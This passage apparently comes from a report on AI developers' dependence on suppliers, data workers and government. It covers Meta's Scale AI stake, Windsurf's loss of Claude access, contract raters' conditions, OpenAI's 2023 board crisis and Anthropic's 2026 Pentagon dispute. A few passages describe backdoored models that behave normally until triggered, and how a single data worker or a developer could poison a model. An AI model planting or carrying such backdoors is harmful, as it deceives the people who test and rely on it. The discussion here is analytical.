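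Scale tried to reduce that suspicion. On June 18, Lennon and Levinson (2025) promised in *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* that Meta would get no access to Scale's internal systems or customers' confidential information. Scale would keep each customer's data separate and hold Meta to the same restrictions as any other customer. Wang would take no part in daily management, and Scale's conflict-of-interest rules included recusal, which means that a director withdraws from a discussion. Scale also cited outside security tests and certificates.

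These measures can keep Meta's staff away from customers' files, but they don't change what Wang already knew. Customers also can't easily check whether a director has withdrawn from a discussion. The assurances came late, several days after Reuters reported that Google planned to leave.

Wang's role at Scale may also have grown since then. Lennon and Levinson compared him to any outside director, but Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026) describes him as Scale's chairman as well as Meta's chief AI officer. A chairman usually has more influence over what a board discusses than an ordinary director does.

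### Scale after the deal

Scale survived, but it grew much less than it had expected. Before the deal, it forecast revenue of more than $2 billion for 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Meta to pay ~$15B for 49% stake in Scale AI* (2025), a summary of a technology talk show. It later told Forbes that its 2025 revenue was just under $1 billion, at most 15% more than in 2024. OpenAI was already looking for other suppliers and the forecast may have been optimistic, so the deal with Meta doesn't explain the whole shortfall. But the total includes Meta's purchases, which the deal was supposed to increase, so sales to other AI developers may have fallen even as total revenue rose.

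In September 2025 Droege said that Scale had grown every month since the deal, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025). That growth could still have followed a heavy loss, if monthly revenue dropped sharply in June and then rose from the lower level. He also said that Scale's newer business, building AI applications for companies and governments, was bringing in $200 million to $300 million.

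Most buyers of these applications don't compete with Meta, so they have less reason to worry about who owns Scale. They include the accounting firm Ernst & Young, the Mayo Clinic and the US military. Scale signed a $99 million deal with the US Army and then, in September 2025, an agreement worth up to $100 million with the Pentagon. In May 2026 the Pentagon raised that limit to $500 million.

Harris (2026), in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million*, explains that any part of the Pentagon can order Scale's products under the agreement without holding a new competition. The products include labelled images for training computer vision models and Donovan, a program that helps military and intelligence staff make decisions. The $500 million is a ceiling, so the Pentagon may spend much less. The agreement makes ordering from Scale quick, but also makes it easier for the military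 to become dependent on one supplier.

Francis deSouza, a former chief operating officer of Google Cloud, became Scale AI's chief executive on August 10, 2026. Scale expected its applications business to overtake its data business within 18 months, according to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026). But deSouza expected demand for data labelling to keep growing.

In early December, Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that prepares data for leading AI developers. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, reports that Scale had about 1,300 full-time employees by the middle of the year. He lists OpenAI and Google among the team's customers, so they may have kept or resumed some work with Scale, or the description may be out of date. Scale says it is still investing in this business. Faisal notes that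 the biggest developers are doing more of their data work themselves, so the latest cuts may have little to do with Meta.

### Windsurf loses Claude before any sale

Windsurf, formerly Codeium, makes a code editor in which AI models help write and correct programs. Many of those models came from other companies, including Anthropic. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* cites a Bloomberg report from early May 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Anthropic then faced the prospect of supplying models to its largest competitor.

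When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models later that month, it did not give Windsurf direct access. Competing coding tools such as Cursor, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Cognition's Devin seemed to have access from the first day, according to The American Bazaar. Windsurf's users could still use Claude Sonnet 4 by entering an access key from their own Anthropic accounts.

On June 3 Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had also sharply reduced direct access to two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Windsurf received little notice and had to look for other companies to run the models. Mohan said Windsurf had wanted to pay Anthropic "for the full capacity", according to *Windsurf says Anthropic is limiting its direct access to Claude AI models*.

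Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan explained the decision two days later, saying that Anthropic wanted to serve customers who would be working with it in the future and that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" (Zeff, *Anthropic co-founder on cutting access to Windsurf*, 2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing power (The Decoder, *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*, 2025).

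The expected sale to OpenAI, which Kaplan gave as the main reason, best explains why Anthropic favoured other customers over Windsurf. The shortage may explain why Anthropic had to favour some customers, but not why Windsurf wasn't among them. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to weaken a competitor, because it had launched its own coding tool, Claude Code, in February. But it continued to supply Cursor, Copilot and Devin, which competed with Claude Code too.

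Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) called Anthropic's decision striking because, as far as outsiders knew, Windsurf was still independent. Windsurf stayed independent for another six weeks.

### How three companies competed for Windsurf

OpenAI's offer to buy Windsurf expired on July 11 without a sale. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* says this was partly because Microsoft, OpenAI's supplier and investor, had rights to OpenAI's technology under an agreement between the two companies. Microsoft owned GitHub Copilot, so if those rights had extended to Windsurf's technology, the sale would have given that technology to a direct competitor.

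Hours after the offer expired, Google hired Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and several researchers in a deal worth about $2.4 billion. The sum covered several years' pay for the people who moved and a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's technology, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses out as Google hires Windsurf's CEO and top talent*. Windsurf could still use the technology and license it to others. Jeff Wang, the head of business, took over the rest of the company.

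On July 14 Cognition agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf for an undisclosed price. Most of Windsurf's 250 employees were still there, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coding assistant startup Cognition acquires rival Windsurf* (2025). Cognition told its staff that Windsurf's editor now had full access to the latest Claude models. Anthropic had withdrawn that access because it expected OpenAI to own Windsurf, and restored it as soon as it expected a different owner.

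### Hiring the leaders and licensing the technology

Google's deal with Windsurf is what the technology press calls a reverse acquihire. The buyer hires a company's founders and the researchers it wants most, and pays to license its technology. The company keeps its name, products, customers and remaining staff. Microsoft's deal with Inflection, Amazon's with Adept and Google's with Character.AI took a similar form in 2024. Meta's deal with Scale was different because Meta bought shares.

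| Deal | Price | Shares bought | People who moved | What else the buyer got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | $14.3 billion | 49%, non-voting | Chief executive and about ten others | Expanded supply agreement |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | None | Chief executive, co-founder and several researchers | Non-exclusive licence |
| Cognition and Windsurf, July 2025 | Undisclosed | Whole company | Remaining staff | Product, brand, business and intellectual property |

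Such deals can be quicker than a full purchase and may attract less attention from competition authorities. They are awkward for customers because the supplier remains the same legal entity. A Windsurf customer had the same contract on July 12 as on July 10, but the people who had led the product's development were now at Google. A clause that lets a customer leave after a change of control might not apply, because nobody has acquired control of the supplier.

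### Harm without a change of control

Scale's customers and Anthropic were all trying to predict whom they would be dealing with. A developer that waits until a purchase is complete may keep revealing its plans to a competitor's future subsidiary for months, or keep building up a product the competitor will soon own, so it has good reason to act on the first credible report. The company being sold can therefore suffer damage while its owners are still negotiating, and abandoning the sale can't undo it.

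The reaction can also make the company being bought less valuable. Scale was useful to Meta partly because it had worked for every major developer, and Meta's investment drove some of those developers away. Without easy access to Claude, Windsurf was less attractive to programmers, which may have weakened its bargaining position. A buyer can limit the loss by keeping talks secret, but in both cases the news leaked before the companies announced anything.

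One reply is that the companies affected coped well. Google was talking to other data vendors within a week, and Windsurf could use other hosts and models until it regained full access to Claude about six weeks after Mohan's complaint. Scale found new customers and kept growing. If replacements are so easy to find, a rival's purchase causes inconvenience but little lasting damage.

This argument is persuasive for Google and OpenAI, which were large buyers in a market with many sellers, but less so for Windsurf. Several of Windsurf's alternatives still ran Claude, so they depended on Anthropic letting other hosts supply a company that it had chosen not to supply itself. Windsurf regained direct access because Cognition bought it, and few companies can count on finding a buyer that their most important supplier approves of. Scale gained new customers, but 200 of its employees had already lost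 their jobs.

Changing vendors also could not erase what Wang had already learned. A neutral vendor is not necessarily safe either, since hackers broke into Mercor nine months later.

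## Dependence on people: contract data workers and key staff

When Alexandr Wang left Scale AI for Meta, he took his knowledge of Scale's customers with him. Every AI developer depends on leading staff who could leave in the same way, and on a much larger number of contract workers who write and grade training material, some for less than $2 an hour.

### How contract workers shape a model

A grader, often called a rater, typically reads a prompt and two answers from a model, picks the answer that better fits the guidelines and marks any rules that the answers break. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a Guardian report in which a worker on Google's Gemini described the job this way. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer a grader would prefer. They then train the main model to write answers that the reward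 model scores highly. The graders' judgement therefore affects answers to questions that no grader saw.

A reward model is usually trained to score answers so that the probability of a grader preferring an answer scored *a* to one scored *b* is 1/(1 + exp(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2.2 points gives 90%. Suppose 90% of careful graders would prefer the first answer, but a fifth of all graders click at random. The first answer's share falls to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%, and its lead shrinks to 1.5 points. The model still learns the right preference, but less strongly. Mistakes that graders share do more damage. If most graders are too rushed to check facts and pick whichever answer sounds more confident, the model learns to give confident-sounding answers higher scores, and collecting more grades won't correct this.

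Expert writers produce model answers for the AI to imitate, or hard problems for it to practise on. Journalists who work for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, draft test prompts and grade answers for accuracy and grammar, according to Nieman Lab. Some projects accept only questions that the AI gets wrong. A writer can spend an hour looking for such a question and earn nothing, according to *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, a Reboot essay by someone who trains AI models.

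The developer rarely deals with its contract data workers directly. Google sends much of its rating work to GlobalLogic, which employs some raters itself and gets others through at least seven staffing firms, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. The two groups surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and found a median wage of $15 an hour and a median tenure of one year with their current employer.

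About 69% of the workers had a target time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. One described having five minutes to check a video that could last three hours. Only 13% said they were properly trained for every task they received. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also report that Google used to tell raters to skip specialised answers they couldn't judge, but in late 2024 began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. The organisers found respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances were probably more likely to take part. The percentages may not hold for the whole workforce, but the short time limits and lack of training that workers reported are a direct cause of bad grades.

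### Lost contracts, lost jobs and lower pay

From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of text passages to workers in Kenya employed by Sama, an outsourcing company. The workers labelled descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse, and OpenAI used the labels to build a filter for ChatGPT. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) found that OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, while the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. Sama said the range was $1.46 to $3.74 and that the $12.50 covered all its costs.

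Workers said Sama expected them to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. The work also required fine judgements. One labeller asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story in which a character's consent became ambiguous counted as sexual violence, and the document that records her question contains no reply.

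Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early. It said OpenAI had asked for images in illegal categories during a separate project. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images. Four employees said managers had told them the reason was a *Time* investigation into Sama's work for Facebook. On either account, OpenAI lost a supplier because of the nature of the work, not price or capacity. About three dozen workers lost their jobs or moved to lower-paid projects.

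In August 2025, more than 200 contractors who rated answers from Gemini and Google's AI search summaries lost their jobs without warning, according to WIRED's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*. Particle.news' *GlobalLogic Cuts Over 200 AI Raters on Google Projects* reports that at least two complained to the US labour board that they had been dismissed for organising. Some of the dismissed raters may have been hard to replace, because Google had been building a team of "super raters" with advanced degrees since 2023 (Goreja, 2025).

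A month later, Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed at least 500 of the 1,500 people who trained its chatbot Grok, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. Direct employment by xAI had not made these tutors' jobs secure. They had taken skills tests just before the cuts and lost access to company systems immediately, though xAI paid them until their contracts ended or until November 30, according to The Decoder's *xAI cuts 500 jobs*. xAI said it wanted specialists instead and planned to increase their number tenfold. By June 2026 it had reportedly paused hiring specialists as well (Miller, 2026, *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure*).

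In November 2025 the data vendor Mercor told thousands of contractors that Musen, a project for Meta, was ending because of "project scope changes", as Business Insider reported. The contractors had expected it to last until December. Mercor soon offered them similar work on a project called Nova at $16 an hour, $5 (24%) less than before, according to dev.ua's *AI startup developing products for Meta fired thousands of people*.

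Experts with higher hourly rates face similar uncertainty. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quotes a magazine report on workers who learned at 7 p.m. that tasks were coming. One asked how long the tasks would last, and another asked "whether I can sleep or not". Nobody in charge answered, so the workers exchanged tips for staying awake.

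### How many workers use chatbots

Critics argue that these conditions also harm the product. Workers who are paid by the task and may lose the work at short notice have little reason to take care, and can save time by giving the task to a chatbot. The developer then receives the output of another model, quite possibly a competitor's, instead of the human judgement it paid for.

The first attempt to measure how much online task workers rely on chatbots was a small experiment in June 2023. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, $1 for each medical abstract they summarised. The researchers had trained a detector on summaries written by people before ChatGPT existed and on summaries written by ChatGPT. Of the 46 new summaries, the detector rated 21 as more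 likely than not to be a chatbot's work, and 15 as at least 98% likely. Keystroke records supported the result, because five summaries had been typed without any pasting and the detector classed all five as human.

The same group repeated the task a month later on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimates chatbot use there at about a third. In a further test with 720 workers, asking them not to use a chatbot and showing the text as an image they couldn't copy reduced the estimate from 27.6% to 15.9%. The chatbot summaries kept more of the important keywords than human ones but were much more alike, so a project's data could look better on average while losing the variety it had paid people to provide.

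Later measurements vary enormously. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) inferred chatbot use from keystrokes and answers in its 2025 survey about drones. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) had more direct evidence. In that study, 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly agreed to share their chat histories and Prolific records, which the researchers matched by time.

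| Study | Period | Platform | Task | Share of work with chatbot help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | June 2023 | Mechanical Turk | Summarising abstracts | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | July 2023 | Prolific | Summarising abstracts | 33–35% |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk | Privacy survey | Over 80% |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Prolific | Privacy survey | Under 10% |
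| Sehgal and colleagues | December 2022–February 2026 | Prolific | All kinds of study | 1.0% |

The 1% figure covers 712,930 submissions and did not rise over more than three years. It may be too low, because about three-quarters of these workers also used other AI services, whose records the researchers didn't have. But the difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap between 1% and a third. Summarising a difficult text is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot, while most studies on Prolific involve quick choices and opinions. None of the studies measured chatbot use at a data vendor. Writing expert answers is more like summarising a text than completing an average survey, so 1% is a poor guide to what a developer should expect.

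These results give little support to the idea that low pay is the main cause. Sehgal and colleagues found that workers were more likely to use ChatGPT on submissions with higher rewards, even after controlling for length. This may be because better-paid tasks are harder, but raising pay alone still might not solve the problem.

Weak checking is a better-supported explanation. Researchers approved 99.6% of the submissions in which workers had used ChatGPT, about the same rate as for the rest. Sixty of these assisted submissions had broken a clear ban on AI and received a decision, and researchers paid for all of them. Of the 408 workers, 21 produced 64% of the assisted submissions, so a platform that tracked workers across projects could remove much of the problem by identifying a small number of people.

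### The evidence for bad or leaked data

Data vendors have had the same trouble. Scale AI's Bulba Experts programme was supposed to provide specialists to train Google's chatbot Bard. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with "spam", including gibberish, false information and text from GPT models, according to internal documents that the magazine *Inc.* obtained and Futurism describes. Scale replied that its safeguards removed spam before anything reached customers. ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) quotes a former contributor as saying the programme had "no authentication at the beginning". The documents are good evidence that bad data entered Scale's system, but they don't show that it reached Google or made Bard worse.

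More recently, in an article reposted by the forum user Infrapink, two AI trainers admitted using chatbots to do their tasks. One had worked for Outlier, which later promoted him to a job that included checking random screenshots of workers' desktops to catch others doing the same. Two anonymous confessions can't show how common the practice is, but they do show that some workers have got away with it.

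Pay differences between countries have created another way round the vendors' checks. Outlier pays according to local wages, so someone using a European account can earn much more than someone using a Kenyan one. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* traced a black market where people elsewhere buy European accounts. The vendor then doesn't know who is doing the work, even if the work is excellent. Someone who wanted to poison a model could also buy an account. The fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that one worker could write enough examples to plant a simple backdoor, though no one is known to have done this through a data vendor.

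The claim that bad treatment of workers leads to leaks rests mostly on argument. A dismissed worker has a motive to pass on confidential instructions, which may be why xAI cut off its tutors' access at once. But the documented leaks had other causes. Hackers stole Mercor's data. Scale managed projects for Google, Meta and xAI in documents that anyone with the link could open, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. Business Insider examined 85 of them, including at least seven confidential Google manuals that described Bard's weaknesses. High turnover may have contributed, because open links are the quickest way to give thousands of temporary workers access, but Scale chose to use them.

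### How OpenAI's staff defeated its board

Contract workers have little individual bargaining power, since vendors can usually find others. A developer's own researchers and engineers are much harder to replace, and in November 2023 OpenAI employees used this leverage to overturn the board's decision to remove Sam Altman as CEO.

In November 2023, OpenAI was controlled by a non-profit organisation whose directors had a duty to its mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not to investors. On November 17, they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Anonymous sources cited by Fortune (2023) said that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had disagreed with Altman over how fast to commercialise AI and how to limit its harms.

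By Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered every OpenAI employee a job in a new research unit under Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman. Staff cited the offer in a letter threatening to leave unless the whole board resigned and Altman returned. "Your actions have made it obvious that you are incapable of overseeing OpenAI", they wrote (City AM, *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns*). About 500 people signed at first, and more than 700 had signed by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

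By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, and three directors were still refusing to resign, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Investors were also pressing for Altman's return, and Microsoft signalled it wouldn't oppose this, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Late on Tuesday the directors gave way, and Altman returned under a new board that kept only one of the four directors who had dismissed him.

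The threat was credible because the staff could have continued largely the same work at Microsoft, which had the computers and rights to much of OpenAI's technology. The directors would have kept the company and its model weights, but almost no staff to develop them. Microsoft could have gained most of a leading AI developer without buying it. Google later did something similar on a smaller scale when it hired Windsurf's leaders.

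It is less clear how many would have left. Signing carried little risk once most colleagues had signed. In the letter, staff wrote that they "may choose to resign", but also that they would leave "imminently" unless the whole board resigned, according to City AM. They also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. The board might have found out how firm the threat was if it could have kept the company running for a few weeks, but it had offered little public explanation and had lost the support of one of its own members.

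Key staff could also stop a hostile owner by leaving. If a buyer planned to abandon a developer's safety commitments, the people who made the company valuable might move to a competitor. This risk deters buyers who want to keep developing better models, but not those who only want to use the existing weights. It also depends on staff agreeing that the owner is hostile, and a generous owner could persuade many of them to stay.

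But OpenAI's staff used this power against directors whose role was to put the mission ahead of commercial interests. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal and found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors may have judged badly, but they had the legal right to dismiss a chief executive and could not uphold that decision against the staff, the investors and the main supplier of computing power. A safeguard that relies on directors overruling all three is weaker than the board's legal powers suggest.

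### Replacing people with models

Developers are now giving models some of the work of both groups. Documents that WIRED saw suggested that GlobalLogic was using its raters' judgements to build a system that would rate answers automatically. Sehgal and colleagues also used a model for such work in their recent Prolific study. Instead of reading all the relevant chats, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna decide which ones showed a worker getting help with a task. People labelled only 100 submissions as a check. Agreement between the model and the people was 0.76, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

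This greatly reduces the number of people needed, but makes each remaining judgement more important. If the people who labelled those 100 submissions had misunderstood the task, the researchers could have approved a model that made the same mistake across the whole study. AI developers now also train on large amounts of text written by other models, but Reboot points out that this text ultimately derives from people's work. An error that a contractor made years ago can therefore persist after both the contractor and the vendor are gone.

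Spending figures show no general replacement of contract workers yet. Mercor's revenue kept growing in 2026, and its contractors received an estimated $410 million in the first half of the year, based on the share of revenue it passes on to them. Mercor may have taken some of this business from other vendors, such as Scale AI, which has just cut jobs in its frontier data team. Both companies' records, along with xAI's change of plan in 2025, are more consistent with a shift from general graders to specialists than with an end to human work.

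Replacing human graders with a model also changes the kind of error a developer faces. Independent graders make different mistakes, many of which cancel out, as with the random clicks in the earlier example, but copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake. If the developer's own model also writes the training material, it may reward its own tendencies, and experiments on subliminal learning suggest that it could pass hidden traits to a successor built on the same base. Checking a sample with people, or with another developer's model, would catch some of these problems but restore part of the dependence that automation was supposed to remove.

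The effect on key staff could be larger. As models take over more of the coding and research, as they are already doing at Anthropic, a developer can lose more of its engineers and still keep working. That would protect it from competitors who hire them away, but it would also make a staff threat to leave, like the one at OpenAI in 2023, less effective against a board or a hostile owner. OpenAI's directors stood to keep the model weights but lose the workforce. An owner whose models did most of the research could continue much of it even if the staff left.

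## A model provider cut off by its own government: Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic itself chose to withdraw Windsurf's access to Claude in 2025, but in 2026 the US government twice cut off customers the company wanted to keep serving. In February President Trump barred federal agencies from using Claude, and the Pentagon told its contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models from foreign nationals, and the company had to switch off both models for everyone.

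### The dispute over military use

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The fullest account of how the relationship broke down is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not directly see how the military used Claude or block a forbidden use by technical means.

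At first the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, did not object to the limits. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop the limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

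On February 24 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The label would treat Anthropic as a threat to national security, whereas using the Act would treat it as essential.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have deprived Anthropic of many customers and most of its computing power, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have military contracts. The formal designation of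 March 3 was narrower, excluding Anthropic from supplying the military's national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor.

### A label designed for saboteurs

Hegseth relied on two laws. Congress wrote the older one, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, after becoming concerned in 2010 that the global production of computer equipment left military networks open to attack. It covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it, for instance by hiding malicious code in a router. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions describe the likely culprits as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". The newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, dates from 2018 and lists similar dangers. According to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026), the label usually goes to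 companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments.

The Pentagon set out its case against Anthropic in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating with the company. Michael dated it March 2, three days after Hegseth announced the label. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation and that its terms amounted to an "operational veto". He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later he emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

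The claim that Anthropic could disable Claude did not hold up. The company gave unrebutted evidence that a model installed on military systems does not change and that Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut it down. The Pentagon then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly poison a new model and supply it as an update.

This is possible in principle. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, models with a backdoor behaved normally until the trigger appeared, so the Pentagon's tests of each new model might miss a backdoor. But any other developer could plant one too, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque models. It singled out Anthropic because it did not trust the company.

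### Two laws, two opposite rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | March 26: judge blocks the label and the wider bans | April 8: court refuses to suspend the label |
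| Main ruling | August 27: label unlawful | September 25: label upheld, 2–1 |

Lin ruled that § 3252 applies to covert sabotage, not to open disagreement about contract terms. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps, such as explaining which milder measures it had considered, and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements. A week later the government told the D.C. Circuit that her ruling did not affect the other label, because the two labels were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

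The D.C. Circuit sided with the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority based its reasoning on the wording of the 2018 law, which refers to a supplier that might "manipulate" a system in order to "deny" its use. It read "manipulate" as skilfully controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow it, so a company's motives made no difference. Henderson thought Congress had meant "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that the majority's reading makes a contractor a supply-chain risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

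This account of the opinions comes from CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology industry group that strongly opposes the ruling. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words describe other threats.

The two rulings apply different laws, so they do not strictly contradict each other. The older law refers to an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system, which implies bad intent more strongly than the newer law's "manipulate". The judges also differed over how far to trust the government. The D.C. Circuit called for "more deference" to the Pentagon on national security, while Lin found that even maximum deference could not justify a decision based on so little evidence.

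On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small number on which to base a forecast.

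### Whether a supplier's restrictions are a risk

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the government's argument better than the Pentagon's memo did, and the argument does not depend on Anthropic being a saboteur. Thayer writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse to do business with it, but argues that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

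As an example, Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. An officer planning an urgent operation could not rely on getting that permission.

This is a good reason to buy from someone else, and Anthropic did not dispute the Pentagon's right to do so. Its lawyer told the D.C. Circuit in May that if the model did not meet the government's needs, the government could simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lin had likewise written in March that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

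The government replied that ordinary purchasing powers would not deal with the risk from Claude inside other contractors' products. This is its best argument for needing a label, since a customer can depend on a model several steps upstream without buying it. But the Pentagon's memo didn't mention the problem, and Lin noted that existing rules already limit the use of excluded subcontractors.

On this evidence, the Pentagon had good reason to change suppliers but only a weak reason to treat an openly stated contract term as sabotage. Other developers who fear the same label may agree to uses that they believe their models can't handle safely, and the military would then know less about the limits of what it was buying.

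### What agencies and contractors lost

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the label, describing the harm as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to MeriTalk. But Anthropic's customers had already been affected.

Civilian agencies began cutting off Claude on the day of Trump's post. The General Services Administration removed Claude from the AI service it runs for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. The National Nuclear Security Administration later told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. On March 2, three days after the post, the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests the department had no complete list of where it used Claude.

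More than 100 corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, even though that work had nothing to do with weapons. Trade associations told Lin's court about terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and said some members would have to re-engineer their products to keep their military contracts.

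Anthropic feared losing 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. It made these predictions while seeking a court order, and they assumed that the full ban would stay in force. Lin blocked the measures 27 days after Trump's post, but the order could not make any customers who had left out of caution return.

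The Pentagon gave its departments 180 days to remove Claude. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by June 15, 108 days after Trump's post, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider". At that pace, moving the remaining third would take another 54 days, which would just meet the deadline.

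The two-thirds figure comes from one side in a lawsuit and counts workflows regardless of their importance, so the hardest third may have been left until last. It is still a useful measure of how long switching takes. A very large customer with an order from the president and a choice of other suppliers had up to a third of the work left after three and a half months. In February, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from, but the June statement implies that the Pentagon had relied mainly on one. The Pentagon's wish to spread the risk makes sense whichever side wins in court.

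### The directive of June 12

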